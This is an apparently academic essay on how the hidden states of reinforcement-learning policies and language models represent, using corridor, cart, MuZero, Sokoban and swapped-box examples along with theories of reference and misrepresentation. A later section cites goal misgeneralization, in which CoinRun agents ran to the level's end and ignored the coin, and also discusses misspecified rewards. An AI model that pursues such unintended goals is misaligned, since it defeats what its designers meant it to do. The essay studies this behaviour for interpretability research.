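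Millikan defines descriptive and directive states by function. A state is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it to bring about the condition it represents. It is descriptive if those mechanisms need the condition to hold in order to succeed, as in her earlier account of content. Millikan calls a state that meets both definitions a pushmi-pullyu representation. A hen's food call is an example. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so its directive content is roughly "come here and eat". But it can feed them only if there is food where the hen calls, so it also has the descriptive content "there is food here".

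On Millikan's account, a positive final value in the corridor unit means both "the goal is on the left" and "turn left". In the failed run, the description was false and the agent carried out the instruction.

Millikan considers such states more primitive than beliefs and desires. A chick with a pure belief about food would also need a desire to eat and a way of combining the two, which philosophers call practical inference. Similarly, a network that holds a pure description must somewhere combine it with information about what is worth getting, and an interpreter can look for that step.

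*Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) sets a stricter condition for directive content. A directive state is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours, as when activity in the premotor cortex produces a grasp with different fingers or from different hand positions. A state that reliably produces one specific behaviour is only a trigger. Ward therefore denies that a motor neuron's firing represents the command "contract", even though it makes a muscle contract. By this standard, the corridor unit merely triggers the turn, and any representational content it has must be descriptive. A state that leads an agent to one particular cell from many starting points would meet the condition.

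### The co-state and the cells that can carry it

Leeftink and colleagues take their claim that hidden states hold value gradients from control theory, where this gradient has the name co-state. It appears in Pontryagin's minimum principle, a condition that any optimal way of controlling a system has to meet. An action costs something now, for instance in fuel, and it also moves the system towards a state from which the remaining cost will be higher or lower. The co-state λ puts a price on that movement, namely the rate at which the lowest achievable remaining cost rises with each variable of the state. The best action minimises

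running cost + λ × (rate of change of the state)

Suppose a cart stands x metres to the right of its target, and the controller sets its velocity u. Let the running cost be ½(qx² + ru²), where q sets the penalty for being off target and r the penalty for moving. With unlimited time, the lowest remaining cost is ½√(qr)x². The co-state λ is the slope of this cost with respect to x, which is √(qr)x, and the best velocity is −λ/r. If q and r are both 1 and the cart is 3 metres to the right of its target, the co-state is 3 and the best velocity is −3.

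Leeftink and colleagues define a class of co-state policies, whose readout minimises a sum of this kind with the hidden state in the role of λ. The update must have the form

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + b(t)

where A(t) and b(t) may depend on the observation and the action but not on the hidden state. The co-state obeys an equation of this form even in a non-linear environment. State-space models such as S4D, S6 and Mamba-2 qualify, and so do the linear recurrent unit (LRU) and two simplified gated cells, minGRU and minLSTM. The ordinary LSTM and GRU don't, because their gates depend non-linearly on the previous hidden state.

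We can infer little about content from membership in this class. The corridor unit's update has the right form, with A = 1 and b = o(t), and its readout also qualifies if there is no penalty for turning, but the unit only keeps a running total of the signals.

If the cart's sensors are noisy, its controller uses an estimate x̂ instead of the true x, and its hidden state is h = Px̂, where P = √(qr). If the penalty weights q and r are both 1, the estimate and the value gradient are the same number. They differ when P isn't 1, but a linear probe can recover either from h, so decoding can't determine which one h represents. Varying q and r can help distinguish them if the policy observes these weights and has trained with many different values.

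| Price of being off target (q) | Price of moving (r) | Estimate | Value gradient | Best velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | −6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

A state that keeps the same value in all three rows holds the estimate. The last row also distinguishes the value gradient from an instruction, because doubling both penalties doubles the gradient but doesn't change the best velocity. Strictly speaking, the value gradient is also a description, but it describes how much the displacement matters rather than where the cart is.

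### What the probes of the co-state found

To test whether trained networks hold the co-state, Leeftink and colleagues had policies bring an oscillator with two variables, v and w, to rest while observing only v. They computed 500 optimal trajectories with exact co-states, trained each type of cell from ten random starting points, and fitted a linear probe from the hidden state to the co-state. For comparison, they also predicted the co-state linearly from the true v and w, which explained 0.870 of the variance on the optimal trajectories. They recalculated this ceiling on linear prediction from v and w for the states each policy visited.

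| Cell | Variance explained, reward only | Gap to ceiling | Variance explained, with co-state loss | Gap to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.885 | +0.024 | 0.915 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.864 | +0.003 | 0.920 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.865 | +0.008 | 0.867 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

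When trained on reward alone, only S6 was more than two standard deviations above the ceiling. The co-state loss is an extra training term that pushes a linear map of the hidden state towards the gradient of the critic, a separate network that estimates future reward. Adding this loss lifted every cell except the LRU clearly above the ceiling. The LSTM and the GRU gained the most even though they don't belong to the class, so the training objective mattered more than the type of cell.

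A positive gap is weaker evidence for the co-state reading than it may seem. The true co-state depends only on v, w and the time left, so the hidden state can't contain more information about it than those do. A cell above the ceiling has some nonlinear function of v and w in a form that a linear probe can read. One such function, v³, occurs in the oscillator's equation of motion. A network could compute v³ to keep track of the oscillator, and the probe might then beat the ceiling even if the network doesn't represent any costs. Adding v³ and similar terms to the baseline would test for this.

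The figures for the co-state loss mainly show that the training succeeded, because the loss optimizes almost the same thing as the probe measures. In five of the six cells, the hidden state also became a better predictor of v and w, so the loss did not replace an estimate with a gradient. For the LSTM, the variance explained rose from 0.810 to 0.971. The loss also improved average returns on two simulated humanoid robots, so it is useful to engineers on either reading. Those robots follow joystick commands that change which movements earn reward, which would make them good subjects for a version of the price test.

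### MuZero's hidden states

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind whose hidden states were not trained to match the world. One network turns past observations into a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state. A third predicts a value, such as the likely winner, and a policy, meaning probabilities for the next move. MuZero uses these networks to search through imagined sequences of moves. It computes a new hidden state from the observations before each search, so unlike an ordinary recurrent policy, it carries its hidden state forward only through imagined moves.

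Over five imagined steps, training compares only the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that the transition between hidden states has no target of its own.

This is a fact about what the designers specified, and by itself it doesn't make the states meaningless. On a theory that ties content to training, MuZero's states can still be wrong, because the search chooses good moves only if the predictions are accurate enough. What the training leaves open is how finely the states distinguish situations. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) offers a precise way to describe this. For a policy π and a function v that assigns values to states, the Bellman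 operator gives

(T v)(s) = expected value of [reward + γ v(next state)]

where γ discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if their Bellman operators always agree on them. They may disagree about anything else. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets a variant of MuZero's training objective in these terms.

A state trained in this way can ignore the colour of a wall if nothing depends on it, but it has to keep some details that don't affect the value, because MuZero also has to predict moves. Two Go positions that are rotations of each other have the same value, but their best moves usually lie at different points, so their states have to differ.

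*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) examined what MuZero's hidden states contain in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The hidden states grouped situations of similar value together, even though states with high and low values often lie side by side in the true state space. This grouping may be evidence that the hidden states are about value, but it could equally reflect how the car moves, because, as the paper notes, situations that are close in the dynamics also tend to have similar values in this task.

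*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) decoded hidden states back into boards and video frames. For familiar positions, the stones in Go were accurate, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. Accuracy fell as the network predicted more steps ahead, and faster in the video games. The ball was probably missing more because of the decoder than because of the hidden state. It covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error, and a program that averages about 359 points in Breakout presumably keeps track of the ball.

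These networks differed from ordinary MuZero, however, because Guei and colleagues trained them with the decoder, and this training favoured states that retained the picture of the board. The experiment therefore shows that a state can hold such a picture with little overall change in playing strength. A probe trained afterwards, with MuZero's weights frozen, could test whether an unmodified state also holds one.

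*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model is poor at evaluating unfamiliar policies. A full description of a game's rules would work for any policy, so this suggests that the hidden states hold something narrower, tied to how MuZero plays. The search partly compensates, because the predicted policy steers it towards moves for which the model is more accurate.

MuZero's predicted policy has both directions of fit. MuZero learns it as a forecast of which moves the search will favor, then uses it to choose which moves to search. The imagined states are more like suppositions, which Chalmers lists among the propositional attitudes alongside belief and intention. Most of them concern moves that nobody will play, but that doesn't make them false. An imagined state is wrong only if its predictions would have been wrong had MuZero made the move.

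### The payoff test in the corridor

Payoffs can serve the same purpose in the corridor as prices did for the cart. Suppose a correct left turn earns 1, a correct right turn earns 5, and the agent sees both payoffs throughout. If h ends at +1, the goal is probably on the left, but the agent should turn right, because turning left earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on average and turning right earns 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. At +3, the agent should turn left, which earns 0.985 on average, while turning right earns only 0.077. An agent that chooses its turns this way reaches the goal in 75.2 per cent of runs instead of 89.6, but its average payoff rises from 2.69 to 2.74.

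Two policies can achieve this:

- The evidence policy adds up the signals from 0, as before, and turns left if 4^h is greater than the right payoff divided by the left payoff.
- The decision policy starts at h(0) = log₄(left payoff / right payoff), adds the signals to that, and turns left if h is positive.

Otherwise they turn right. Both make the same turn in every run, and if the payoffs are equal, all their hidden states are the same too. With payoffs of 1 and 5, the decision policy starts at −1.16. The table shows what happens after the signals +1, +1 and −1, and what happens if the interpreter transplants the final value from the run with equal payoffs.

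| Situation | Evidence policy | Decision policy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payoffs | h = +1, turns left | h = +1, turns left |
| Right pays 5 | h = +1, turns right | h = −0.16, turns right |
| Right pays 5, transplanted h = +1 | turns right | turns left |

The evidence policy holds a description. Its state is the same for all payoffs, and the readout combines the state with the payoffs in a simple practical inference. The decision policy's state holds something directive. It shifts with the payoffs, and after the transplant it produces a left turn even though turning right is worth more. The policy needs no further information about payoffs to act on this state, just as a chick needs no separate desire to act on the hen's call, though one could also read −0.16 as the true statement that turning right is worth slightly more than turning left.

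This test can't be run on the original corridor policy, which has no input for payoffs. A policy with such an input would also have to be trained on varied payoffs, or it might ignore them. The interpreter also has to check which part of the hidden state changes, because a network could hold the evidence in one unit and a copy of the payoffs in another. The hidden state as a whole would then change with the payoffs even though the network's description of the goal stayed the same.

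A remaining philosophical objection comes from Artiga, who argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu states, the core assumptions of theories like Millikan's imply that all representations are. The evidence policy shows why this is hard to rule out. Its value of +1 works exactly like the conditional instruction "turn left unless the reward on the right is more than four times the reward on the left". If the policy only chooses turns, its behaviour gives no reason to read the value as a description rather than an instruction.

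The case for calling a hidden state a description gets stronger as more kinds of decision depend on it. Suppose the agent can also buy another signal before it turns, or bet on which side the goal is on. An instruction would then need a new clause for every choice and every price, whereas the description "the goal is on the left with probability 0.8" covers them all.

### Stored plans

The path channels in Sokoban could represent a prediction that a box will go right or an intention to push it right. Changing the payoffs doesn't show which, because a change in the policy's planned actions should also change its prediction of its own behaviour.

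Millikan thinks human intentions are a special kind of pushmi-pullyu state. The hen's call has one content as a description and another as an instruction, but an intention has the same content as both. If a brain already stores what it is going to do so that it can guide its actions, storing the same thing again to plan around those actions would be wasteful. A plan stored in a network would fit this account if editing it changed what the agent does, and if other parts of the network relied on it as a fact about the future. The Sokoban agents show signs of both, since an edit that put a blocked square on the agent's path often led it to push the box out of the way.

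A pure prediction would also cover events that the agent doesn't control. An interpreter could test for this by training a Sokoban agent on levels where conveyor belts sometimes move the boxes. The path channels carry predictions if they mark the squares that a box will cross on a belt, but are closer to intentions if they mark only the agent's own pushes.

Anscombe's question about which side is at fault suggests another experiment. The interpreter overrides one of the agent's moves, pushing it off its planned route to a square from which the old route and a new one are equally short. If the stored plan works as an instruction, the agent should return to the old route more often than one starting from that square with a blank state. If the plan is only a forecast, it should change to match whichever route the agent now takes. A plan that the agent can resume from many different squares would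 also satisfy Ward's condition.

The number of errors an interpreter finds depends on whether a hidden state is read as a description or an instruction. A path that the Sokoban network abandons was a mistake if it was a prediction, but if it was an intention, the network may only have found a better plan.

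## Deciding whether a state refers to a particular object

A state can be true of the world without referring to any particular object in it. "Some box in this room holds a reward" is true as long as at least one box does, so it stays true if the reward moves from one box to another. "That box holds a reward", said while pointing, becomes false when the reward moves, even if every other box holds one. Philosophers call content singular if it concerns a particular object, and general if any object of the right kind could make it true.

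Many policies can be interpreted using general content alone, without claiming that their states refer to particular objects. In Sokoban, the agent earns the same reward whichever box ends up on whichever target, and the path channels are tied to squares rather than boxes. If two boxes instantly swapped places, every channel would be as accurate as before. Nothing in the network's behaviour supports the claim that a channel refers to a particular box. An interpreter who claims that another policy's state refers to a particular object needs an account of reference and a test that could show the claim is false.

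### What theories of reference require of a hidden state

According to the oldest account, a name refers to whatever fits a description speakers associate with it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces this view from Frege to John Searle, who held that different speakers can rely on different descriptions. One speaker may know Aristotle as Alexander's teacher, and another only as the most famous philosopher from Stagira. A description may also fit nothing. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Frege accepted that some names in ordinary language have a sense but no reference, and discusses "Odysseus" as a hard case.

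Bertrand Russell's *On Denoting* (1905) analysed phrases such as "the box by the door". For Russell, "The box by the door is full" means that exactly one box is by the door and that it is full. Any box could make this true, so the content is general even though the phrase looks like a name. A hidden state picks out an object by description if it carries information about properties that only that object has. When two boxes look alike, those properties have to be positions or past events.

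Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) attacked description theories with cases in which people refer to someone they can't describe correctly or uniquely. A person who thinks that Einstein invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, and someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman orator still refers to Cicero. Kripke proposed that a name reaches its bearer through a chain of speakers that began when someone gave the bearer that name. *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) points out that a causal link alone isn't enough, because Kripke also required each new speaker to "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he heard it from.

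In a recurrent policy, the causal chain runs from the object to an observation, from the observation to h(t), and from each hidden state to the next. An interpreter can trace the whole chain because she knows every update. Updates have no intentions, so something else has to determine which links preserve reference, perhaps whether training shaped them to retain information about the object. A causal account allows a state to be about a box even if all the information it carries about the box, including the box's location, is wrong.

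Gareth Evans thought this too permissive. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he held that to think about an object, a person must know which object it is, for instance by keeping track of it in perception. He imagined someone who once saw two indistinguishable steel balls rotating about a point and now believes nothing about one that he doesn't believe about the other. Evans found it plausible that this person can't have a thought about just one of the balls, although both caused his memory.

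The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that people keep track of an object with a visual index, which stays attached to the object as it moves but doesn't record what it looks like. In 1988, he and Ron Storm tested people with identical shapes, some of which flashed before all of them began moving unpredictably around a screen. People could follow about four or five of the shapes that had flashed. They couldn't have done this by remembering what those shapes looked like, since all the shapes were identical. For a hidden state to refer in this way, some part of it has to follow the object along its path, and the policy has to use that part to reach the object.

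### The swapped boxes

An agent watches a handler put a reward into box A, on the agent's left. Box B, on the agent's right, looks identical but is empty. The handler then changes the scene, and the agent chooses a box. Boxes keep their contents when moved, and any copy of a box is empty. The table shows the agent's choice under three interpretations of its hidden state.

| What happens before the choice | The state carries a place | The state carries a description of looks | The state carries the object |
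|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | left (A) | either box | left (A) |
| A and B change places in view | left (B) | either box | right (A) |
| A and B change places behind a screen | left (B) | either box | left (B) |
| A goes to a shelf in view, and a copy takes its place | left (the copy) | any of the three | the shelf (A) |
| A leaves the room behind a screen, and a copy takes its place | left (the copy) | either box | left (the copy) |

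The changes made in view distinguish all three interpretations. An agent that chose between the two boxes at random would pick A in all ten visible swaps only once in 1,024 attempts, on average. The interpreter should mix swaps with trials in which nothing moves, because a policy that always switched sides would also pass a test made only of swaps. She should also use a policy trained with moving objects, since one trained only with stationary objects may fail for lack of training.

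Behind the screen, an agent that tracks A goes left because it has observed no movement. Its choice is the same as that of an agent that stored only a place, but the interpretations locate the error differently. If the state carries a place, it is false that the reward is there. If it carries the object, A still holds the reward, and the only mistake is about where A is. (A policy trained with frequent hidden swaps would have reason to choose at random. Its situation would be that of Evans's observer with the steel balls.)

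A description can include more than an object's appearance. If a lamp stands beside box A, the state might encode "the box by the lamp". While the lamp stays there, this description predicts the same choices as a location would. To tell the two apart, the interpreter has to move the lamp in view of the agent without moving the boxes.

"The box that the reward went into" is harder to rule out, because it fits A wherever A goes and so predicts every choice in the last column. Tricking the agent doesn't settle whether its state is about A or about whichever box fits this description. If the handler pretends to fill A but secretly puts the reward into B, the agent goes to A in both cases. It falsely believes that A is full if its state is about A, or that the box the reward went into is on the left if its state is about that box. The hidden state itself may provide better evidence. In some runs,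 the agent could learn that A is full by looking inside, without seeing anyone fill it. If the part of the state that guides its choice is the same as when it watched the reward being placed, that part doesn't represent the placing, which the description mentions.

### Following a box with one unit or two

The corridor policy needs only a small change to pass the test. Suppose there is one of the identical boxes at each side of the corridor's end, and the three signals indicate which side the full box is on. After the last signal, the boxes sometimes swap places in view of the policy. The policy adds up the signals as before, and multiplies h by −1 whenever it sees a swap. If h was +1, a swap changes it to −1 and the policy turns right, following the box that was probably full.

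At every step, a positive value in this policy means that the reward is probably on the left, and the swap replaces one belief about sides with another. Each state is therefore about a side, and nothing in the policy stands for a box, even though its successive states follow the box.

A policy with two units can make the same choices in a different way. One unit, e, holds the evidence that the box initially on the left is full. The other, s, is +1 while that box is on the left and −1 while it is on the right. The policy turns left if e × s is positive. A visible swap flips the sign of s but does not change e.

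The designs differ when the agent knows several things about the same box, such as that it is probably full and that it is locked. In the one-unit design, the network needs a separate number for each fact and has to reverse all of them at a swap. In the other design, reversing s redirects every fact at once. An interpreter can therefore change s without moving anything and check whether the agent now treats the box on the right as both full and locked. If so, s works much like one of Pylyshyn's indexes. This seems to be the best evidence for singular content that an intervention could provide, and testing only the agent's choices would miss it.

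### What depends on history alone

Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975) describes a planet, Twin Earth, that resembles Earth in every visible way, but the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, the inhabitants of both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Putnam held that the word nevertheless refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids each community has dealt with.

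A researcher can build a Twin Earth for a policy by running it in two simulators with the same starting conditions. The observations, actions and hidden states match exactly, but each run has its own box A. The two hidden states refer to different boxes on a causal or tracking account, but have the same general content on a description account. No experiment on either network could decide between these conclusions, because the networks are identical.

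Transplanting memory between tasks raises the same issue. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, an agent that received another task's memory searched for the key where the key had been in that task. On a strict causal account, the memory still referred to the other task's key and was accurate, but the agent mistakenly applied it to the wrong room. The simpler interpretation is that the memory was false of the room the agent was in. In training, the policy only had to find the key in the current room, so its state seems to work like the phrase "the key here", whose reference depends on where someone uses it, unlike that of a name such as "Peano".

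A hidden swap can affect whether a belief about an object is true in a way that no policy could benefit from representing. Behind the screen, the handler might exchange the two boxes, or leave them in place and move the reward from A to B. In both cases, the agent then faces two identical boxes with the reward on the right, and everything it will observe or earn is the same. In a simulator, the two cases may differ only in which list entry has which coordinates. But if the agent's state refers to A, its belief that A is full is true after the exchange and false after the transfer. This difference can't explain why the agent succeeds or fails. An interpreter who reports it is drawing on her theory of reference rather than on anything she found in the network.

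### Entity states in language models

Experiments on language models show how a network can keep facts about different objects separate. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5 on texts that describe changing situations. In the Alchemy texts, people give instructions to drain, pour or mix beakers of coloured liquid. TextWorld generates text adventures with rooms, keys and chests. The researchers trained linear probes to recover which statements about each object were true at the end of a text. The table shows the percentage of objects, then of whole situations, for which the T5 probe and three baselines got every statement right.

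| Method | Alchemy: objects | Alchemy: situations | TextWorld: objects | TextWorld: situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe of an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess each object's most frequent state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

Training clearly adds information about the situations. But the figure for TextWorld objects is high in large part because the objects are predictable, and for single beakers the T5 probe beats an untrained network by only about 11 points.

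The researchers probed for an object's state at the mention of a different object to find out where the network stores information about each one. In Alchemy, this did barely better than guessing the most frequent state, so information about a beaker was mostly at the words that mention it. In TextWorld, it lowered the score by only 1 to 3 points, so the facts about one object were nearly as easy to read from the mention of another as from its own. The network seems to keep separate records for separate objects in Alchemy but not in TextWorld.

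The researchers tested whether the models use these records by intervening on their activations. They took two texts about the same beakers, one with an instruction that emptied the first beaker and one with an instruction that emptied the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the text in which it was empty into the other text's activations. T5 then produced instructions that suited two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the unmixed texts. For BART, the figure rose to 57.7 per cent from 20.4 and 16.1. Neither text described both beakers as empty, so the models combined the two records.

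These records may still be about positions rather than beakers. The texts call a beaker "the first" or "the second", and the beakers never move, so a state about the second beaker and a state about the second place are true in the same situations. A text version of the swapped boxes would distinguish the two. After "The first and second beakers change places", an interpreter could check whether the model has moved the contents from one record to the other or changed which beaker each record is about.

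Later work studied how models connect a name to its attributes. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", and found evidence that a model marks a name and its attribute with matching vectors. When they swapped these vectors, the model answered as if Alice and Bob had swapped cities. Such a vector resembles an index because it connects facts to Alice without describing her. But it connects them to her name in a text, which does not show that the name refers to anyone.

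A model can also identify which individual fits a description without naming it. *Before the Word* (2026) summarises a finding by Biran and colleagues that, when a question involves an unstated entity, the model identifies the entity in early layers and carries out the remaining step in late ones. Copying a later layer's activations back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 per cent of the wrong answers, apparently because this left more layers for the remaining step.

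Recurrent networks can track objects that are out of sight. *Learning Object Permanence from Video* (Shamsian et al., 2020) describes a network with two recurrent parts that locates a target even while another object covers and carries it. One part selects which object to follow, such as the cover that the target is under, and the other estimates the target's position. This division resembles the corridor policy with separate units for the box and its side. However, the network was trained on the target's correct locations and took no actions. To show the same in a policy, an interpreter would need to run the visible swaps and change the part that selects the object.

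### Whether language models' words refer

A language model produces names of people and things it has encountered only in text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that these names may still refer. They imagine Luke, who knows of Peano only from reading the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" and repeats it in a message. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved it, but Luke has still made a claim about Peano, despite knowing nothing true about him. His words refer to Peano because they have a history that leads back to him. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, it would not be about anyone, because it would lack that history. The words on which language models train do have this kind of history.

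Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, explain that the answer matters because if "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, a mistake in its biography of Peano is false only under a reader's interpretation. They accept the argument from history for a narrow class of words, such as proper names, but not for the rest of the language. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, and a language model has none. The referent of "us" depends on whom the speaker has in mind. More fundamentally, they follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that people, rather than words, refer to things, and they deny that a model can form the intentions needed to refer.

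Intentions are also the main difficulty for names. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, for Kripke, a speaker can borrow a name's reference only by intending to defer to earlier users. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states like ours but argues that the names they use still refer, because training preserves the reference those names had in the data. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* replies that training uses the texts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. It instead bases the truth or falsity of a model's output on what the model's designers intended. It compares this to an automatic email from a bank to a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an account. Nobody has either man in mind, but the purposes of the bank and its customers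 determine which Samuel the message is for.

Ostertag argues that even if reference didn't require intentions, a word's history would not determine what it refers to. The history of "water" on Earth involves H2O and not XYZ, which explains why the word doesn't refer to XYZ. But every sample of H2O contains oxygen, so that history also involves oxygen, and "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because they use "water" for different things in different experiments.

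In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's internal vectors, as well as its words, could be about the world. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them connect a representation to sensory representations, to other words, to what another speaker understands, or to a database. Only the fifth, referential grounding, explains how anything in the system comes to be about the world. Their conditions for it resemble those in Dretske's later theory. A state has to carry information about a thing and have acquired the function of carrying that information.

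They conclude that a model doesn't need a body or a camera. To support this, they imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network trained to continue the recordings. Its representations of words would be richly linked to sights and movements, but the network would still have only other people's data, just as a language model does.

### Which arguments apply to a policy

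Mandelkern and Linzen's argument relies on the history of words, so it doesn't show that the states of a box-finding policy refer, since the policy has no words. The objection about deference doesn't apply to the policy either. Luke has to borrow the reference of "Peano" from other speakers because he never met Peano, whereas the policy's causal chain starts at the box itself. The policy also has a location from which "here" and "that one" could pick something out, which Baggio and Murphy say language models lack. Their claim that only people refer would still count against the policy, but it is mainly about speaking, and a state can keep track of a box without anyone speaking.

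The policy is a simpler case than a language model under Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions. The box affects its observations directly, and training favours updates that keep information about the box if this leads to reward. In a simulator, the object at the start of the causal chain is a virtual box, an entry in a program's memory. When the same policy later controls a robot, its new states can refer to physical boxes, because the reference is fixed anew in each episode.

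Ostertag's problem carries over, since the state's history involves the box's front face and the reward inside as well as the box. But the handler can vary these separately, unlike H2O and its oxygen. If the handler moves the reward from A to B while the agent watches, a state that tracks the reward should lead the agent to choose B. If the handler then repaints B's front or turns B around, the agent should still choose it. The interpreter can narrow down the referent in this way as far as the policy's behaviour distinguishes the candidates.

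Rhee (2026) argues in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that we cannot inspect other people's reference directly, and that we attribute it to them because they can distinguish cases, identify the same thing again and accept corrections. Rhee has conversation in mind, but a policy could meet each of these conditions without language. The swapped boxes test whether it can distinguish A and identify it again. To test correction, we can let the agent open A on the left and find it empty, then swap A and B while it watches. If the agent has learned that A is empty, it should now go left to B, but if it has learned only that the left side is empty, it will go right and open A again.

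## Checking for error and for rival interpretations

An agent that opens box A and finds it empty has something to correct only if its earlier state was false. Most theories of content therefore require that a state can occur even when its content is false. If the content always shifted to fit the situation, it could never explain a mistake.

### The disjunction problem

Theories that equate content with information have trouble meeting this requirement. Jerry Fodor discussed this as the disjunction problem in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Suppose that seeing a horse usually causes a certain mental state in someone, and that seeing a cow on a dark night sometimes does too. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and that she mistook the cow for a horse. But if the state means whatever reliably causes it, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", which is true on both occasions.

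In the corridor, the final value is positive either when the goal is on the left and most signals were correct, or when the goal is on the right and most signals were wrong. If the value means that one of these two things happened, it is never false. This disjunction is equivalent to saying that most signals indicated "left". Because the goal affects the unit only through the signals, the disjunction problem here is the same as the problem of choosing whether the value refers to the signals or to their source.

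Dretske first proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period, when a teacher ensures that only the right things trigger it, and that errors come later. This doesn't help with the corridor policy, because 10.4 per cent of its training runs were misleading too. Fodor proposed instead that cows cause the "horse" state only because horses do, whereas horses would cause it even if cows did not. He wanted this dependence to hold in the present, whatever the learner's history. But the corridor unit adds up every +1 it receives, so a misleading +1 would still raise h if left goals stopped producing +1 signals. The dependence Fodor needs appears only over training. The policy would not have learned to turn left at positive values if left goals had not usually produced them.

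### Counting errors in the corridor

The number of errors depends on the interpretation.

| Interpretation of the final value | How often the state is wrong |
|---|---|
| The goal is on the left (if positive) or on the right (if negative) | 10.4% of runs |
| Most signals indicated "left" (if positive) or "right" (if negative) | never |
| The goal is on the left with probability 4^h / (1 + 4^h) | no single run can show it wrong |

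The third interpretation has to be judged over many runs. A state is calibrated if the goal is on the left in a fraction p of the runs in which the state gives "left" a probability of p. The corridor unit is perfectly calibrated. But calibration alone is a weak test, because a unit that stays at 0 in every run is also perfectly calibrated if 0 means a probability of 1/2.

Average surprise is a more demanding measure. The surprise in a run is −log2 of the probability that the state assigned to the goal's actual side. It averages 0.41 bits for the corridor unit and 1 bit for the unit that stays at 0, which carries no information about the side. In the corridor where signals are only 60 per cent reliable, the policy still reaches the goal in 64.8 per cent of runs, which is better than guessing. But if the unit keeps the content it had in training, its average surprise rises to 1.20 bits, so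 the probabilities it assigns are worse than having no information.

### What training rewarded

On Millikan's theory, the rewards given in training favour reading the hidden state as representing the goal rather than the signals. Runs in which the signals were misleading received no reward and did not contribute to the policy being kept, so only the goal half of the disjunction explains why the policy exists.

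This argument is stronger when there are more kinds of evidence. Dretske pointed out in *Misrepresentation* (1986) that an animal may detect the same thing through several senses and learn new cues for it. A content that listed all the cues would be clumsy and would keep changing, whereas the thing they indicate stays the same. If the corridor policy also received tones and learned within an episode which tone went with which side, "the goal is on the left" would be the simplest description of what its positive states had in common.

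Reward cannot determine what a state is about when two candidates always occurred together in training. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. Every rewarded run in training had ended at both a coin and the end of a level, so the reward does not determine which of the two the agents' states were about. In the new levels, a state was false if it meant "the coin is at the end", but true if it meant "the end is that way", in which case the agent was pursuing something its designers had not intended.

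A misspecified reward causes a different problem. Suppose the corridor's designer wants the agent to reach the goal, but the program gives a reward whenever a sensor in the chosen arm fires, and a stray box can also trigger it. On a theory that ties content to training, a positive value means roughly "the sensor on the left will fire", which can be true even when the goal is on the right. The designer would count such a run as an error, but the program would still reward it. An interpreter who appeals to training therefore has to check what the reward program measured, because its documentation may only describe what someone meant it to measure.

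### Whether a representation must be able to misrepresent

Harding wants misrepresentation to explain a network's failures, so her test starts with a failed run. The interpreter moves the state towards the true value of a property while leaving information about other properties unchanged. If the output improves, the state had misrepresented that property. Nobody can directly observe how the rest of the network reads the state, so Harding uses accurate probes as stand-ins. She recommends training several probes and checking that the edit moves all their predictions.

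In the corridor run that ended at −1 with the goal on the left, the interpreter would change −1 to +1, and the agent would reach the goal. Correcting the state in every failed run would raise the success rate from 89.6 to 100 per cent. If the state is about the signals, it needs no correction, because the signals caused the failures.

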